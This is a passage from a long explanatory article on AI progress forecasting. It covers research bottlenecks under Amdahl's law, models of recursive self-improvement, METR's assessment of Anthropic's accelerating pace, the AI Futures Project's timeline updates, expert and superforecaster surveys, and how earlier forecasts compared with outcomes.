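times faster. Suppose 80% of a 100-day project runs 50 times faster. That part shrinks from 80 days to 1.6, the rest still takes 20 days, and the whole project runs about 4.6 times faster. Even infinite speed on the 80% would only make it five times faster. It would help much more to bring another tenth of the work up to the faster speed, which would make the project 8.5 times faster.

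The slow part's share of the total time also rises from 20% to 93%. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI similarly expects that hard-to-automate tasks could constrain progress as they become a larger share of researchers' work. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Software development already shows a gap of this kind. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, releases would rise by 30% if coding were a little over a third of the work and became 2.8 times faster while nothing else changed. Downloads did not rise to match the additional releases, but that may reflect demand more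 than AI's abilities, since people have limited time to try new programs.

Amdahl's law can understate the gain because it assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. When code becomes easier to write, researchers can build tools and run experiments that were not worth the effort before. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though researchers also had more computing power.

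The share of work that AI speeds up can also grow. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. But this assumes that software research can be automated with no weak step left, which the other side doubts.

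### How strong the feedback loop is

If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep it going without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. The condition is

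L = r × e × c > 1.

Here e is the proportional increase in effective research effort from one more ECI point. The return to research, r, measures how much additional effort improves algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. The last factor, c, converts that efficiency back into ECI points.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 and c at about 6.5. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, which is enough to produce the next point. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

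At 9%, L is about 0.56. Each point gained leads to another 0.56 of a point, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. If staff and computing power grow steadily and L stays constant, capability in this model eventually grows 1/(1 − L) times as fast as it would without feedback. A loop can therefore more than double the pace of progress and still be too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

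These numbers could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and individual productivity differs from total research effort. But while their calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, they also mention an estimate of tenfold. With that higher figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. They add that the effect of each ECI point is probably increasing. In a July note for METR (2026), two members of the team write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

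Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. With Cunningham and colleagues' values for r and c, this would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times. The two estimates differ so much because nobody has measured this effect well. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong.

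Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not speed up progress in every ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. This acceleration requires only the narrow ones, so AI research could speed up while progress on messier work remained slow. They consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. Faster research might still improve the weak abilities later, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn from much less data.

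The loop could also stall within AI research. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can reduce the amount needed for only one of them. Even if that amount falls to zero, the total only halves. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making finished models run more efficiently, and less with designing new model architectures.

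### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence so far. Its main finding is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This is based partly on scores from the company's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Since ECI points track doublings of METR's time horizon, scores rising twice as fast would mean the horizon doubles in half the time.

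Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

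Anthropic had published lower figures. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Naam wrote his essay before METR published these results.

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

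A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a steady loop with a strength of only 0.5 would eventually double the pace, but a stronger loop would also reach that point before going higher, so a single figure is not enough to tell them apart. AI's share of the speed-up has also changed. Lorica notes that other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025.

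In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Yet the company's models were improving only twice as fast. This gap fits the idea of bottlenecks. By Amdahl's law, a twelvefold speed-up on about 55% of the work would double the overall pace. The comparison is only suggestive, because METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and a faster researcher may still have to wait for computing power.

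People still direct the research. The Indian Express reports that most of the acceleration comes from researchers who use AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarising METR's conclusion that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

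Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the remaining human work will limit the pace. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. However, Infobae reports that METR is not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

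## How the choice of benchmark shapes experts' forecasts

METR's assessment of Anthropic moved some forecasts by years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had given even odds that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would arrive by about 2030. After the assessment, he moved that date to 2027, Mowshowitz reports. In a survey that spring, the median AI expert had expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 2050. These people can all see the same public benchmarks, but their dates differ partly because they watch different results and mean different things by AGI. They would probably still disagree even if they agreed on every benchmark score.

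### From a measure to a belief

In *On Jaggedness*, Coey distinguishes people who judge AI by its best performance from those who judge it by its worst. The best performance keeps improving, so those who watch it see fast progress. Every model so far has made basic mistakes on some tasks, so those who watch the worst performance see slow progress. Coey thinks the gap between best and worst is growing, which could push the two groups further apart as evidence accumulates. A pessimist could in principle watch the best performance and argue that even this will change little. In practice, he says, people who watch the best performance seem much more likely to be optimists, though he gives no data.

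A definition of AGI can affect forecasts in the same way as tracking AI's worst performance. If AGI must match people at everything, it arrives only when the slowest-improving ability reaches human level. Coey imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from what was known in 1904 and still lose to the best human at selling business software. That system would not be AGI under a definition that covers every occupation.

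The forecast date for AGI also depends on how closely abilities are linked. Suppose ten abilities each have a 90% chance of reaching the human level by 2035. If they all depend on the same underlying progress, the chance that all ten reach it is also 90%. If they are independent, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every ability and still give very different dates for AGI.

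People can also come to treat a well-known chart as a measure of AI as a whole. Naam writes that METR's chart was for years one of the clearest ways to convey that AI was growing exponentially and would soon surpass human intellect. Other famous charts of a coming take-off often use the same data, so someone who has seen several may think that separate sources agree, when most of the evidence comes from one suite of software tasks.

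A single benchmark can support opposite conclusions. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects to people citing one of its two leaderboards as evidence that AI has caught up. That leaderboard leaves out questions from prediction markets. Superforecasters ranked first in April 2026 on the other leaderboard, which includes those questions, and led the nearest AI on them by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment runs the superforecaster programme, so it has an interest in the result. But it also points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in mid-2024, and the AI systems are now answering different ones.

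### Guessing one ability from another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports experiments on how people draw conclusions about AI from a few results. Online participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The 18,972 responses cover 79 kinds of task.

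Most random pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change them. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A statistical model trained on the responses predicts that people will revise their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

People sometimes revised their expectations of a model wrongly. After seeing a model correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy, they became more confident that it could tell which of two stories described something clearly morally wrong. Llama 2, a model from Meta, answered the Hume question correctly but got the story question wrong.

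Mistakes like this can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who gives the weaker model only arithmetic problems gets no wrong answers. If the same user assumes the stronger model can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

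Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing their answers with the beliefs that people would probably form. GPT-4 matched those beliefs best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but it came last, with 0.379 out of 1, when the scoring suited a user who wants to be 99% sure. The much smaller Alpaca came first on that measure with only 0.392, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking is not very reliable.

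In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) help explain which results impress people most. They gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it did for another 222 participants, who predicted how a person would do. When participants then saw a result, they became much more pessimistic if the AI had failed an easy problem and much more optimistic if it had solved a hard one.

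An olympiad medal and the car-wash question are extreme examples of AI succeeding at a task that is hard for people and failing at one that is easy for them. Inferring high general ability from the medal or low general ability from the car-wash failure relies on the same assumption, that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI as for people.

The assumption can persist even after repeated feedback. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, seeing the result each time. People were better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and AI was far better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. But 34% of participants ended up using the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when it appeared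 as a neutral black box.

Dreyfuss and Raux also showed about 900 current or expecting parents answers from other people's conversations with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless but differed in how understandable the mistake was. For a question about which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the less understandable mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Most of the chatbot's answers were in fact very useful.

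These participants were not AI specialists, and the models they judged are now old. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a newer laboratory study, reports a further effect it calls self-projection. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research in which management consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged what it could do, and in which radiologists gained no accuracy from good AI predictions because they weighted the predictions wrongly. But these professionals are experts in their own work, not in AI. *Position* (2024), a critique of unscientific claims about AGI, argues that AI experts also tend to interpret an opaque system in human terms, partly because they are under pressure to appear competent. It bases this on psychological theory, not on a test of experts.

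Forecasters' own explanations show that striking results influence them in both directions. Malcolm Murray, a contributor to the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian in January 2026 that many people had lengthened their forecasts over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened theirs in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding. This may have been reasonable, but one model's success changed both the latest point on his chart and the level AI had to reach.

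### What the AI Futures forecasts rest on

The AI Futures Project explains its forecasts in unusual detail. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used three measures to predict when the "Automated Coder" would arrive: METR's time horizon, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the leading AI company's revenue. The Automated Coder arrives when that company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

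For each measure, the forecaster has to decide what level is high enough, and this choice matters a great deal for time horizons. In April, Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon he required from three years of work to one. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. The best 80% horizon that month was about 1.5 hours. With a constant doubling time, his old assumptions would give a date in late 2031 and his new ones late 2029. The lower requirement accounts for nine months of that difference if it is applied before the shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo's own estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both of his dates are earlier than the constant-doubling ones because he expects AI to speed up its own development and includes this in his model.

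Even a year of work may be too high a requirement. Cotra argues that most very long software projects consist of shorter tasks that different people could do. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size by dividing it among themselves. She thinks this probably won't work fully, since dividing up a project requires understanding the whole. But going from 80 hours to a working year takes only four to five doublings, or about a year and a half at Kokotajlo's pace.

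The project now gives most weight to the speed-up of programming, because the level required is easier to estimate. Its simplest model assumes that the speed-up minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The number must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

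The forecast date depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. An Anthropic staff survey gave an estimate of 4, which would move the date to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would put it in spring 2030.

Revenue is easier to observe, but it is harder to say how much revenue would mean that coding had been fully automated. The AI Futures Project found that all three methods gave similar dates, which it considered somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

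*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, forecasts a milestone further ahead, the "Superhuman AI Researcher". At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The table shows forecasts from some of the update's methods.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
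| Extending the trend in research taste (judgement about which ideas to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's estimate of its pace, so they share any error in those figures. METR's report also surprised the forecasters. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Progress may be faster than they thought, or METR's estimate may be too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that progress is faster, and all of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or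 governments deliberately slow development. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results from April and May. The report defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived only once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

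The median expert thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happens, expects it in 2050. Superforecasters say 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century would move the experts' point of even odds from 2050 to about 2057, if one treats the panel's medians as a single forecast.

Such a strict definition leads to a later date than a forecast for automated coding, for example. The forecasting site Metaculus has two AGI questions with different criteria, so "the Metaculus date for AGI" is ambiguous too. Mowshowitz notes that people also use "timelines" for the time until AI has a physical impact on the world, or until humans can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

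But differing definitions cannot explain why the AI Futures Project's forecasts are so much earlier than the expert panel's. The project's forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work and will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher standard of skill than the panel's 90th percentile, yet the panel's median expert gives only a 25% chance that AGI will arrive by 2039, if it arrives this century.

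The panel's requirements on price and agreement might add a few years to its forecast, and the AI Futures forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. New evidence also explains some of the difference, since the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. But that report moved Lifland's forecast by about three years, which is small compared with the remaining gap.

Company forecasts show the same pattern. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets Anthropic's phrase "powerful AI" as AI that could fully or almost fully automate AI research and much of the scientific work that people can do remotely. That definition is demanding, and early 2027 is a very early date for meeting it.

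The clearest evidence is the panel's forecast of when AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success on METR's tasks, because this question leaves little room for different definitions. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so reaching eight hours required about 2.4 doublings. That would take until March 2027 at the growth rate METR measured since 2023, or until August 2027 at the slower rate since 2019. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Experts therefore expected progress to slow even on the benchmark where it had been fastest, unless they were allowing for METR's difficulty in measuring such long tasks.

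### How earlier forecasts turned out

In his October 2026 review, Todd finds that almost everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better, but company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that events the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast fairly well.

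An earlier tournament had a similar result. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months in 2022. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports when the participants expected AI to win olympiad gold. The table compares this and other forecasts with what happened.

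| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Year of olympiad gold | 2030 (experts), 2035 (superforecasters) | 2025 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
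| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

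Not everyone underestimated AI, and the accuracy of forecasts depended on who was asked as well as on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where they were 20 points too low. Todd's figure for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was lower than the 40% these forecasters expected for the end of 2025.

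Some older forecasts were good. Six years before ChatGPT, experts in a survey predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* concludes that their predictions were about right overall.

Cotra's experience shows how a forecast can fail when it is unclear which of two trends to use. In January she guessed that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. She started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and went higher because growth might have sped up. The middle 60% of her probability covered about 15 to 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours. She also relied on evidence from outside METR's tasks, such as agents that had written a C compiler. METR can no longer measure such long horizons accurately with its old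 tasks, so it may be impossible to check her new estimate against the chart that prompted it. Todd made the same mistake in early 2025, when many of his forecasts were about halfway between the faster and slower trends.

*AI 2027* made the opposite error, though a smaller one. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of their scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). They later raised this to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. Some of their predictions were still too slow. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

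Most of these questions are about benchmarks, which forecasters prefer because the answers arrive soon and are hard to dispute. Mathematics and programming have also been among the fastest-improving abilities, so the record mainly shows that people underestimated fast progress where it occurred. It is weaker evidence about abilities that improve slowly. No one has a comparable series of forecasts for clock reading, research judgement or long-form writing. By contrast, Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

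### Disagreements that better benchmarks would not settle

Some experts expect slow change because they think the world itself changes slowly, regardless of how well AI does on tests. In the panel's 2025 survey, which Gizmodo describes, experts gave a 23% chance to a rapid scenario for 2030 in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. One respondent wrote that radical change in major systems "just takes longer than 4-5 years". Another expected thousands or even millions of bottlenecks that would become visible only once AI had sped up everything around them.

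The panel's views on AI's impact changed little even after a year of rapid gains. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They may have been stubborn or thought that benchmark scores had little to do with the question. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words of explanation in total.

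The way forecasters earn their reputation may also affect their forecasts. Most superforecasters qualified by predicting geopolitical events, and research has found that their accuracy persists over several years. Expecting little change is often a good strategy in geopolitics. It would be a bad one for a technology that grows exponentially, but a good track record in other fields can't show whether AI is such a technology.

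A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that AI company leaders' statements are weak evidence because of their position, and points to outside experts who give far later dates. Company leaders do gain when investors believe progress is rapid. But they also see unreleased models, and by Todd's count their forecasts have been more accurate than those of most outsiders. Todd concluded in an earlier review, *Shortening AGI timelines* (2025), that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

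Someone who defers to experts must therefore choose which group to trust. In a comment on *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, a sceptic notes that the median date for AGI moves past 2045 if the forecasts come from AI experts or superforecasters instead of users of the Effective Altruism Forum. Mowshowitz instead trusted what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal pace, so METR's report changed his forecast little. He asks why others had needed METR to confirm what the companies said.

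Forecasters can also change their dates without any new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its estimate for full coding automation by about three to five years, mainly because the forecasters changed how they modelled AI's contribution to AI research. That shift was larger than the one METR's new data helped cause the following April.

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why sceptics and experts concerned about AI's dangers continued to disagree. One of the sceptics says in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten that their group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists. The commenter was one of the two specialists and had already written about why they expected AI to change the world gradually. Because the institute chose participants for their opposing views, the study can help explain why such people disagree, but it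 cannot show how common each view is among experts.
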